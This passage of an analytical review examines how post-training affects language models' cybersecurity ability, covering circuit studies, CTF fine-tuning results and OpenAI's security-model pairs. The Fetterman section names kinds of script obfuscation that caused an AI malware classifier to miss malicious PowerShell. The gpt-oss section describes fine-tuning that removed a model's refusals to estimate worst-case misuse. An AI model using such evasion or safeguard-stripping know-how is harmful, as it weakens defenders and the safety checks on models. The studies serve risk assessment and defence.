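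The changes also depend on the training method. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many attention heads to a small model's circuits, and most of them stayed. Reinforcement learning added fewer heads, dropped many of them as the reward fluctuated, and ended with a small set. This fits the behavioural evidence that worked solutions can give a model information that its own attempts do not.

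However, the evidence that the additional heads do the reasoning is mixed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, switching them off lowered the score on the 2024 AIME competition from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, switching them off raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent. A head also counts as new if it becomes important enough to enter the circuit only after training, so it may have done the same job more weakly before.

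### Reinforcement learning with a fixed set of features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked individual features through training. This is normally difficult because separately trained autoencoders number their features differently. The team collected activations from the starting model and all its later checkpoints, trained one autoencoder on all of them, and froze it, so that a given number, such as 4,974, referred to the same feature at every stage.

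The main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 600 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each feature *f*, the team measured the change in its average activation between the first checkpoint and the last:

$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. The features that grew were active on arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. The ones that shrank were active on the objects and units in the problem, and on connecting text. Training seemed to change the layout of the answers more than the mathematics.

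To check this, Du and colleagues scored the answers in three ways. The strict score counted only correct answers inside the markers required for the reward. The lenient score counted correct answers with or without the markers, and the third counted how often the markers appeared. They then steered the starting model with the features that had grown.

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Markers present |
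|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the model's strict score but raised its lenient score by only 3.3 points. That is four problems if the test had 120, as the published confidence intervals imply. Most of the apparent improvement came from putting answers in a form the checker could read. Steering reproduced all of the improvement in this table, although the paper's abstract gives the share as around 80 per cent.

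The team also examined the 29 school word problems that a different base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong when it always chose its likeliest next token but got right after reinforcement learning. With 64 samples per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5 per cent of its samples were correct, so most of these problems were well within its reach.

Arithmetic was harder to transfer to the starting model than formatting. The team identified a few features that the trained model seemed to use for arithmetic. Removing them cut its lenient score on school word problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing a set of formatting features changed the score by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a chosen level in the starting model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active while the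 trained model wrote but faded in the starting model.

A separate comparison suggests that the improvement on the word problems didn't come from a new ability. Before reinforcement learning, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, almost level with the 76.0 per cent it reached after training. The failed injection shows only that the improvement isn't a fixed direction that researchers can add to the model. On MATH-500, a harder set, the same kind of prompt closed only about a third of the gap, so training may have contributed more there.

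Longer training improved the model's mathematics somewhat. The first run had levelled off because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. After 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size, the lenient score reached 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 for the starting model, and the markers appeared in 98.3 per cent of answers. Formatting changed first, with about 86 per cent of the growth in features complete within 50 steps. The gains in reasoning accumulated more slowly, so a shorter run would not have shown them.

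The autoencoder may also have missed some changes, because it left about half the variation in the activations unexplained and the team measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The abstract mentions an artificial benchmark for testing whether reinforcement learning can create new features, but the paper reports no results from it. Causal tests were inconclusive in the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

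### A security classifier that became easier to fool

*Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) applied these methods to a defensive task, deciding whether a PowerShell script is malicious. PowerShell is a scripting language that administrators use to manage Windows computers, and attackers use many of the same commands. The study compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model descended from Llama 3.1, with Meta's general assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It used 293 pairs of scripts. Each pair had one malicious and one harmless script that shared a suspicious command or other indicator, so a model couldn't classify them by the indicator alone.

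In Foundation-Sec, much of the evidence passed from a head in the first layer to a group of heads in layer 12. Patching four of the layer-12 heads reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89, but changed the verdict in only 87 of the 293 pairs, so other parts of the model also contributed. Llama used the same first-layer head, but different heads dominated in layer 12 and the evidence was more spread out. Fetterman concludes that security training concentrated an existing circuit and gave particular command names more influence over the verdict.

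Foundation-Sec correctly classified every script in a set of 74 pairs, while Llama classified 95.3 per cent correctly. Llama's seven errors were all harmless scripts that it flagged as malicious. If these pairs came from the main set, which included only scripts classified correctly at the start, that selection may have contributed to Foundation-Sec's perfect score.

Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the model had initially classified correctly, changing their form but preserving their behaviour.

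| Kind of rewriting | Variants tested | Missed by Foundation-Sec | Missed by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct substitutions | 44 | 6 | 0 |
| Commands or text reassembled when the script runs | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| Changes of upper and lower case | 63 | 9 | 0 |

Sixteen of Foundation-Sec's 19 misses came from four groups of four variants, and it missed every variant in those groups. The weaknesses are therefore narrow, but an attacker needs only one that works. In the missed scripts examined most closely, the attention heads in layer 12 still carried evidence of malice, but feed-forward blocks before layer 13 reversed its effect, so it pushed the verdict towards "harmless". Llama did not show this reversal.

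Part of the contrast could be due to Llama's greater caution. Llama raised more false alarms, and its average margin in favour of "malicious" was more than twice Foundation-Sec's, so the margin could drop further before Llama missed a malicious script. The rewritten set contained only malicious scripts, so it couldn't show whether Llama would also flag rewritten harmless ones. But greater caution doesn't explain why, for one family of commands, replacing the command name with a neutral average made Foundation-Sec more confident that a script was malicious and made Llama less confident.

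This test could help defenders because it pointed to a weak family of commands before anyone had rewritten a script. But it didn't single out the other family in which Foundation-Sec missed whole groups of variants. Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. Telling the model to judge a script's overall purpose fixed the misses from one kind of substitution, but misses rose from 5 to 12 in one set of 43 case changes.

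It is less clear what caused the weaknesses. Fetterman suggests that the training data linked certain command names too closely with malice, but Cisco, where he works, says Foundation-Sec was trained for general security knowledge, not for classifying PowerShell. Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained separately from the same base model, so comparing them can't show which stage of either model's training produced the difference. The circuit they share probably comes from that base model.

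### Why an inherited circuit can still support a new skill

Foundation-Sec and Llama use largely the same circuit, but one misses scripts that the other catches. If models can share a circuit and still fail on different inputs, their skills can differ too. A circuit may contain general-purpose components that find a position, copy a word or compare two numbers, and training may combine these into a procedure the model didn't carry out before. Wang and colleagues found that joining the circuits for two kinds of arithmetic approximated the circuit for a problem that needed both well.

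They also found circuits in models that usually got the answer wrong. They scored each circuit by how well it reproduced the model's own performance, so a circuit can score highly even if the model can't do the task. Finding much the same components before and after training therefore doesn't show that the earlier model had the ability. Additional components don't prove that an ability is new either, since the extra heads in the arithmetic models performed the same functions as the old ones.

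These studies also differ greatly from the security work that causes the most concern. Most of the detailed experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many traced a single decision, such as the choice of an object, an option letter or a verdict on a script. Developing an exploit may take thousands of tokens and many rounds of testing, with important decisions throughout.

Researchers could learn from tracing the circuits of a model that clearly gained an ability in behavioural tests, such as the one Sun and colleagues trained on Manufactoria. If its circuit were almost the same as the starting model's, they could no longer treat inherited circuits as evidence that training taught nothing new.

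## How far does security training improve open-weight models?

Security training has typically raised the scores of small open-weight models on capture-the-flag tasks by 5 to 11 percentage points, while a stronger open model from OpenAI barely improved. Much of the improvement looks like better use of skills the models already had. But the evidence for this is limited, because few studies gave the original models more than a handful of attempts.

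### Imitating successful attempts

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 challenges from past competitions into working practice targets. Two large open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3-0324, tried to solve them, sometimes with a public write-up as a hint. The team kept 486 successful attempts, covering 274 challenges, and removed the hints from them. It then used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate those attempts.

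The test consisted of 323 other challenges: 91 at high-school level (InterCode-CTF), 192 at university level (NYU CTF Bench) and 40 at professional level (Cybench). The 32-billion-parameter model solved 71 of them (22.0 per cent) before training and 103 (31.9 per cent) afterwards. Half of the 32 additional challenges were at high-school level and only five were at professional level. The two smaller models each solved 18 more challenges after training.

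The comparison may overstate the gain from training by giving the trained models three attempts per task and the untrained models one. The paper presents its scores as single-attempt results but also describes sampling three attempts per task. Its scores for the untrained models are identical to those in an earlier single-attempt study by the same team.

That earlier study, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used no practice targets. DeepSeek-V3-0324 played both a contestant and the computer receiving the contestant's commands. The copy playing the computer could read a human write-up of the real challenge, and it gave small hints when the contestant got stuck. The team found that the contestant struggled to finish without these hints. The simulation produced 9,464 attempts for training. On the same 323 tasks, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent, the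 14-billion model from 20.1 to 29.1, and the 32-billion model from 22.0 to 33.4.

### A few hundred examples or several thousand

Larger models seem to need fewer examples. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 32 more tasks after training on the 486 real attempts and 37 more after training on the 9,464 simulated ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 18 and 32. We would expect this if the larger model already had more of the necessary skills and needed only a few examples to use them. But real attempts may also teach more per example than simulated ones, so the amount of data isn't the only difference.

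Training on the smaller data set also updated the weights only about 61 times, because the team went through the 486 attempts twice in batches of 16. That is fewer than the several hundred updates that have often been enough to undo a model's safeguards, and it seems very few for teaching a difficult subject from scratch.

However, the scores rose gradually, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed only a handful of examples to unlock abilities they had hidden. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8 per cent after training on 100 attempts, slightly below its untrained score of 20.1. The 32-billion model improved almost in proportion to the amount of data. Similarly, in Cyber-Zero, the 14-billion model's score on the high-school tasks fell from 60.4 per cent to 58.2 after training on a tenth of the challenges, but reached 73.6 after training on all of them. The models may have been learning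 something new from each batch of examples. Alternatively, the smaller runs may have been too short, since 100 attempts gave the model only about 12 updates. Training for longer on the same 100 attempts would help to separate the two explanations.

The trained models sometimes did better than the models they imitated. After Cyber-Zero training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 108 tasks, compared with 98 for DeepSeek. It solved more of the university tasks (26 against 12) but fewer of the professional ones (7 against 11). In CTF-Dojo, training on Qwen3-Coder's attempts alone raised the same Qwen3 model to 29.4 per cent, above Qwen3-Coder's 24.5. Greenblatt and colleagues also saw this when demonstrations from a weaker model brought out part of a hidden ability. But the security-trained models may instead have improved because of the human write-ups or practice with the agent software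 used in the test.

When Zhuo and colleagues put matching write-ups in the prompt, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved 24.3 per cent of the practice challenges, up from 17.2 per cent. That is about 47 more challenges, although only 150 had a matching write-up. So the model could often carry out a solution once shown the approach. A write-up reveals too much of the solution to count as elicitation, but the result suggests that the model had more trouble coming up with ideas than typing the right commands.

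Only Cyber-Zero measured pass@*k* beyond one attempt, and it did so only for the two smaller models, with up to five attempts. On the university tasks, the trained 14-billion-parameter model solved 7.7 per cent with one attempt and 9.6 per cent with two, while the untrained version solved 2.0 and 3.0 per cent. The trained version stayed ahead through all five attempts. In mathematics, base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with their trained versions, so five attempts are too few to show whether the untrained models would catch up here.

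### Software engineering agents and model size

Although hacking and programming overlap heavily, models trained in software engineering did worse on hacking tasks than general models of the same size. Cyber-Zero tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models made by further training a Qwen2.5 coding model to fix problems in software projects. Before any security training, the 7-billion-parameter version solved none of the 323 tasks, while the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 10.8 per cent. The 32-billion version solved 12.7 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent for the general model.

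Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skills such as debugging don't transfer to security, but their results suggest that software training had made the models bad at working outside the format they knew. When they read the smaller software-trained model's attempts, they found that it was failing to follow basic instructions. A fairly small amount of security training seems to have corrected this. Afterwards, that model scored 16.7 per cent, and the general model given the same training scored 16.8. The larger pair also scored similarly, at 26.3 and 27.9 per cent.

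A starting score of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill, especially when the model has recently learned to do something else. The small software model went from zero to 54 solved tasks after security training, which by scores alone would be the best example of a new ability. But the general model of the same size could already solve about 35 of the tasks without that training.

After security training, the larger models in every family tested still solved more tasks than the smaller ones. Among the Qwen3 models, the gap between 8 and 32 billion parameters widened slightly, from 8.7 to 10.2 points. However, the trained 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, at 23.2 per cent against 22.0.

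### Reinforcement learning on generated puzzles

Imitation requires a person or a model to solve the tasks first. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) instead had Llama-3.1-8B learn from its own attempts. They wrote a program that generates cryptography puzzles, each with a hidden flag, and trained the model on 1,700 easy ones. The model could write and run Python code. It received a reward of 1.0 for the right flag and up to 0.6 for good form, such as code that ran without errors.

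After training, the model solved 88 per cent of unseen easy puzzles at least once in eight attempts, up from 35 per cent before. Those figures match a test of 17 puzzles, with 6 solved before training and 15 afterwards. A revised version of the paper reports a rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The 10 per cent figure matches the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, including harder ones, so the two baselines probably come from different tests.

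In the revised version, the model that solved 90 per cent of the puzzles at least once solved only 14 per cent of them in five or more of the eight attempts. Training therefore gave it a reasonable chance on most puzzles but didn't make it dependable. If all the puzzles were equally hard, it would succeed in about one attempt in four, compared with about one in 76 before training. At its rate of one in 76, the untrained model would need roughly 175 attempts per puzzle to reach 90 per cent. The researchers allowed only eight, so they can't rule out that the untrained model would have reached 90 per cent with more attempts.

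Their description of the early failures suggests that the model already had much of the skill. It often wrote suitable code but made up an answer before seeing the result, and some of those scripts would have produced the correct flag. During training, the share of code that ran without errors rose from about 39 to 56 per cent, and the share of answers in the required format rose from about 40 to nearly 80 per cent. An agent scaffold that blocked answers until the code had finished might have produced part of the gain without training.

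The effect of the hints is less clear. In the first version, training with hints raised the score on easy puzzles by 53 points, while training without them raised it by 6. In the revised version, training without hints reached 88 per cent, compared with 90 per cent with them. The first result suggests that the model needed additional information to make progress, but the second gives little support to that idea.

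The researchers also tested the model on picoCTF, a collection of exercises written for students. In the first version of the paper, the model's score rose from two to three out of eight cryptography challenges. The revised version refers to 120 challenges and a rise to 18 per cent, but its text and table give different starting scores, 10 and 7 per cent. The agent couldn't efficiently handle the files attached to 95 of those challenges, which would have kept its score low however well it understood cryptography. The gains are a modest sign of transfer, and better habits with Python could explain them.

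The results of a multiple-choice test are even harder to interpret. Training raised one version of the model's score from 4 to 19 per cent on 135 cryptography questions, with eight attempts at each question and four to eight options to choose from. Muzsai and colleagues see this as evidence of a problem-solving skill that carries over to new formats. But if each question had one right answer, random guessing would find it at least once in eight attempts 66 to 90 per cent of the time. Such low scores suggest that the model mostly failed to submit a usable answer both before and after training, so the improvement may have had little to do with cryptography.

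### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

All the models so far began with obvious weaknesses. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a stronger one. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make it. The team simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger version, gpt-oss-120b.

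They trained it on 264 CTF tasks at high-school, college and unclassified levels, then tested it on professional ones. Its score rose slightly, but stayed within the margin of error of the original. It also scored below o3, OpenAI's proprietary reasoning model, which the company considered well short of its High threshold for cyber capability. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints, so the networks were too hard to reveal a small improvement.

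OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI had a reason to hope for that conclusion because it wanted to release the model, but it also had better training tools than most attackers would.

Wallace and colleagues report that the same kind of attack worked much better in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser, neither of which helped with hacking. The original model never refused the cyber tests. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 per cent of the time. A model that refuses most security requests, as GPT-5.6 Sol does, could show a much larger change under the same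 training, even if its skill stayed the same.

The remaining failures were mostly general. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, guessed when it should have kept working, and dropped promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively as an agent, so another 264 tasks were unlikely to fix these problems.

This helps to explain why CTF-Dojo got better results than the OpenAI team, which used a similar method, supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3, and saw no improvement. If CTF-Dojo mainly taught the Qwen3 models to work patiently and use their tools properly, gpt-oss would have had little to gain from such training. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different tasks and agent software.

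None of the other methods the team tried added more than four percentage points. For repeated attempts, it fitted this curve to its results:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success in one attempt, and $\alpha$ allows for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. The attempts are independent when $\alpha$ = 1. If *p* were 0.2, about seven independent attempts would solve 75 per cent of the tasks. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367, which at the same *p* would put $\alpha$ at about 0.31. Repeating an attempt therefore seems to help this model much less than it would if the attempts were independent. An attacker could realistically make 367 attempts only offline.

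The small gain also depends on how the test was scored. The team's margin-of-error calculation implies that the main CTF scores allowed 12 attempts per task. If so, the training could have made the model more reliable at a single attempt without changing those scores much. The training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker with better data might have got further, so the study's "worst case" is an estimate based on one serious attempt.

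The estimate is also for a model that is now more than a year old, and open-weight models have improved since then, even at small sizes. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general model, averaged 77.2 per cent on 35 general benchmarks, about the same as the older Qwen3-14B. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, Qwen3.5-9B scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 64.2 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has nearly eight times as many parameters. These benchmarks don't test hacking, but gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, so a better general model would probably do better at the same security tasks even before special training. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

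### Models that know more about security

Other developers have focused on models' security knowledge. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe the initial training of Cisco's Foundation-Sec, the model family that missed some rewritten PowerShell scripts in Fetterman's tests. They continued pre-training the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 5 billion tokens of security text and tested it before adding any instruction training, so their comparison isolates the effect of the added pre-training.

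The largest gain was in matching descriptions of known software flaws to a standard list of causes, where accuracy rose from 63.0 to 72.0 per cent, slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On questions about cyber threats, accuracy rose from 62.3 to 66.2 per cent. Scores on two broader sets of security questions hardly changed, with one staying at 84.8 per cent and the other falling from 73.5 to 72.3. The general knowledge score fell by 2.4 points.

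Both models saw five worked examples before each question, so learning the format probably doesn't explain the nine-point gain. The training text included pages from public databases of security flaws and attack methods, which cover much the same material as the two tests where scores improved. The model probably learned new facts during training and may have seen some of the answers. The gain counts as a result of post-training only under the broader definition of that term.

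Knowledge tests can also miss a change in what a model will do. WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B is an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 tuned for offensive security. Kassianik and colleagues found that it scored within a point of the original Llama on all four sets of security questions. It may still be better at attacking systems or more willing to do so, but those tests don't measure either.

The effects of the later stages of Foundation-Sec's training are harder to judge. The family now includes a reasoning model trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On two cyber-threat tests run by Alibaba Security AGI Lab, it scored slightly below Meta's general assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 64.1 per cent against 66.8 on one and 50.8 against 52.0 on the other. But it often failed to give valid answers on the lab's general benchmarks, so formatting problems may partly explain its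 lower cyber-threat scores.

The lab's own model, XekRung, started from Qwen3-8B and went through all three stages: continued pre-training on 5 billion tokens, supervised fine-tuning on about 300,000 examples, and reinforcement learning on about 120,000 prompts. Its average on 15 security benchmarks rose from 72.0 to 81.0 per cent, while its average on general benchmarks fell by less than a point. These results compare the starting model with the one produced by the whole pipeline, so they can't show how much any one stage contributed.

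Some of the nine-point gain may come from a low starting score. On one set of questions about cyber threats, Qwen3-8B scored 37.6 per cent, the larger Qwen3-14B scored 64.6, and XekRung scored 70.5. That test accounts for about 2.2 points of the improvement in the average. Qwen3-8B's score was so inconsistent with its other results that problems with the answer format may have lowered it.

The reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for three of the benchmark tasks: identifying the cause of a flaw, estimating its severity, and extracting attack methods from a report. Practising those tasks should raise the scores, whether or not the model becomes a better analyst in other ways. The lab also left out problems that the model solved in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts, so this stage is better suited to improving reliability than to teaching the model something it almost never does.

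The lab trained XekRung to carry out security work. The training included CTF attempts produced in the style of Cyber-Zero, and contests in which one model tried to exploit code and another tried to fix it. But the 15 benchmarks contain only multiple-choice questions and short analysis tasks, and the lab has put off reporting results on longer agent tasks until it releases a larger model. XekRung's published scores are therefore evidence of better security knowledge and analysis, but they don't measure how well it can break into or defend a system.

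### Drawn out, learned or unclear

The table puts the main results together. The CTF scores in the first eight rows are averages over the same 323 tasks.

| Training | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Dojo, 486 attempts | Qwen3-8B | CTF tasks | 13.3% | 18.9% | 1, possibly 3 |
| CTF-Dojo, 486 attempts | Qwen3-14B | CTF tasks | 20.1% | 25.7% | 1, possibly 3 |
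| CTF-Dojo, 486 attempts | Qwen3-32B | CTF tasks | 22.0% | 31.9% | 1, possibly 3 |
| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 attempts | Qwen3-8B | CTF tasks | 13.3% | 23.2% | 1; up to 5 in a separate test |
| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 attempts | Qwen3-14B | CTF tasks | 20.1% | 29.1% | 1; up to 5 in a separate test |
| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 attempts | Qwen3-32B | CTF tasks | 22.0% | 33.4% | 1 |
| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 attempts | SWE-agent-LM-7B | CTF tasks | 0% | 16.7% | 1 |
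| Cyber-Zero, 9,464 attempts | SWE-agent-LM-32B | CTF tasks | 12.7% | 26.3% | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on 1,700 puzzles | Llama-3.1-8B | Easy cryptography puzzles | 35% | 88% | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, revised version | Llama-3.1-8B | Cryptography puzzles | 10% | 90% | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, revised version | Llama-3.1-8B | picoCTF | 7% or 10% | 18% | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning on 264 CTF tasks | gpt-oss-120b | Professional CTF tasks | – | Slight rise, within the margin of error | Apparently 12; larger numbers estimated |
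| Continued pre-training, 5 billion tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Matching flaws to causes | 63.0% | 72.0% | 1, averaged over 10 trials |
| All three stages (XekRung) | Qwen3-8B | 15 knowledge and analysis tests | 72.0% | 81.0% | 1 |

The software engineering agents are the clearest case of training that drew out an existing ability, because similar models could solve many of the tasks without it. Much of the gain on the cryptography puzzles probably also came from existing ability, since the untrained model was already writing code that could have produced correct answers. The gain also falls short of the standard for a fundamental change, because on average the untrained model succeeded more often than once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model succeeded less than half the time. Some individual puzzles might meet the standard, but the averages can't show which.

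Foundation-Sec's ability to match flaws to their causes is the best candidate for something newly learned. The model improved after training on a large amount of relevant text, mainly on closely related questions, and the gain remained when both models were given examples to follow. However, this was an increase in knowledge, and the study did not test whether it helped the model attack or defend anything.

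The Qwen3 results are harder to classify. The large early gain at 32 billion parameters seems to come mostly from abilities the model already had, while the smallest model's need for thousands of examples suggests that it may have learned more. Because the original models are free to download, researchers could test this directly by running the original 32-billion-parameter model several hundred times on the tasks that only its trained version solved, with good prompts and the same agent software. If it solved most of them, the training had mainly improved its reliability. Researchers could look for a new skill at any step where it kept failing.

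The measured change for gpt-oss was too small to classify. XekRung's gain in knowledge could have come from new facts, practice with particular question types, or better formatting. Its ability to carry out an attack or a defence has not been measured.

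## How much does specialist security training add to a frontier model?

In 2026 OpenAI turned three of its general models into security models. GPT-5.5 became GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, GPT-5.6 Sol became GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and GPT-6 Astra became GPT-6 Cyber in November. Each pair is a natural experiment because the two models differ mainly in the security training at the end. On four comparisons with published percentages, the security model led by 4 to 14 points, but on two others the general model did better. Some of the lead may come from fewer refusals and longer reasoning rather than greater skill.

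### What the pairs leave unmeasured

Both models in each pair are post-trained, so the comparison misses everything that changed between the base model and the general one. OpenAI already describes Sol's results on security tasks as state of the art. Let *B*, *G* and *S* be the scores that the base model, the general model and the security model would get on the same test. Then

$$S - B = (G - B) + (S - G)$$

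and the pairs measure only *S* − *G*. Suppose the general model scores 32 and the security model 40. If the base model would score 30 with good prompts and tools, post-training as a whole added fairly little. If the base model would score 2, post-training added nearly everything, and most of it came before the security training began. The pair would look the same in both cases.

A small difference between the two models is therefore poor evidence that post-training can't teach security. General post-training may already have taught Sol much of what security training would cover, or OpenAI may have done only a little extra training. A large difference would be just as hard to interpret, since security training could bring out skills that the base model already had but general post-training left unused.

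OpenAI says that it built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, but it is also unclear whether that means the finished product or a slightly earlier checkpoint. If it was an earlier checkpoint, Sol may have had some late training, perhaps in refusing requests, that the security model never had. Comparing the models would then measure the effect of two different final stages of training, and Sol's might have reduced its performance.

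### Scores for the three pairs

The June pair has the most complete figures. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores on CyberGym, a software vulnerability test, and Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* adds scores on two harder tests, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro. For the August pair, OpenAI's written account ranks the models but doesn't give their scores.

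| Models compared | Test | General model | Security model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | +3.8 points |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | +6.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | +13.55 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym, new version | Behind | Ahead | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Finding unknown flaws | Behind | Ahead | – |
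| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Finding flaws and reporting them | Ahead | Behind | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitBench, 300 turns | Ahead | Behind | – |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Finding flaws in websites | 32% | 40.3% | +8.3 points |

The August results are the most informative about where the training helped, because OpenAI included tests on which its security model did worse. Two of the tests look similar. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on the first, which grades the flaws a model finds in an open-source project and how well it writes them up. Sol did better on the second, which gives a model an open-ended instruction to look for flaws in a project that contains a known one, and awards points for severe flaws, working demonstrations and a good report.

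OpenAI's explanation for the second result, that the reports were short, can't be complete, because the write-up also counts in the first test. Either GPT-5.6-Cyber found flaws serious enough to make up for its thinner reports, or the two tests weight the writing differently. A team that mainly wants complete bug reports might reasonably choose the general model.

Results on ExploitBench were also mixed. With a limit of 300 turns, Sol solved more tasks than GPT-5.6-Cyber and used its tokens more efficiently, but its lead shrank at 600 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber may therefore have had the skill to solve some of the tasks it failed under the lower limit, but needed more turns to finish them.

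OpenAI's risk assessment gives a modest estimate of the August gain. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on Sol in "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for", and placed both models in the same category of its safety framework, High but below Critical. We would expect practice to improve performance on tasks close to the training, so this improvement is weaker evidence of a general rise in security skill than improvement on unfamiliar tasks would be.

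In November OpenAI added a test in which the model looks for flaws in web applications. The scores in the table come from ETV Bharat, and Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* adds that the models had no access to the source code. The score is recall, the share of existing flaws that a model finds. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a model can raise its score by reporting more suspected flaws, even if it is no better at recognizing real ones.

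The other prominent November figure compares two security models. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1, which OpenAI calls a relative improvement of 51 per cent. The June pair shows almost the same relative improvement on ExploitGym, 52 per cent, but it compares a general model with its own security version. The November figure combines the effects of a better parent model and whatever OpenAI changed in the security training, so it can't show how much each contributed.

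OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra even without refusals, and Astra is the right parent model to compare it with. But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes the claim as covering "most cyber tasks", so Astra may have been as good or better on some, as Sol was in August.

### Discoveries without a comparison

OpenAI also cites flaws that its security models found in real software. GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine, and Google has fixed one of them (CVE-2026-15903). GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known Firefox problems were worse than people had thought.

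These are considerable achievements, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparable effort by the general model. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, told Help Net Security that the browser had already been hardened with several generations of frontier models. That makes the 81 flaws more impressive, but it doesn't show that Astra would have missed them, because a new search may find new flaws just by covering different code or running for longer.

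It is even harder to tell how much a specialist model contributed when several models work together, because the group's success doesn't show which model did the difficult part. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber alongside other models to develop exploits for a critical flaw in Brotli, a tool for compressing data. It also used GPT-6 Cyber with other models in its own tests, where agents combined flaws to break out of virtual machines.

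Customers' accounts have a similar weakness. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that "earlier models" had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. Those models may not include Sol. OpenAI also chose which customers to quote.

### Could refusals explain the lead?

A benchmark usually counts a refusal as a failure, so a model can improve its score just by trying more tasks. Suppose the general and security models are equally skilled, the general model refuses a share *r* of the tasks, and the security model refuses none. If the refused tasks are of average difficulty, the general model's score is $G = (1-r)S$. The refusal rate that would explain the whole gap is then

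$$r = 1 - \frac{G}{S}$$

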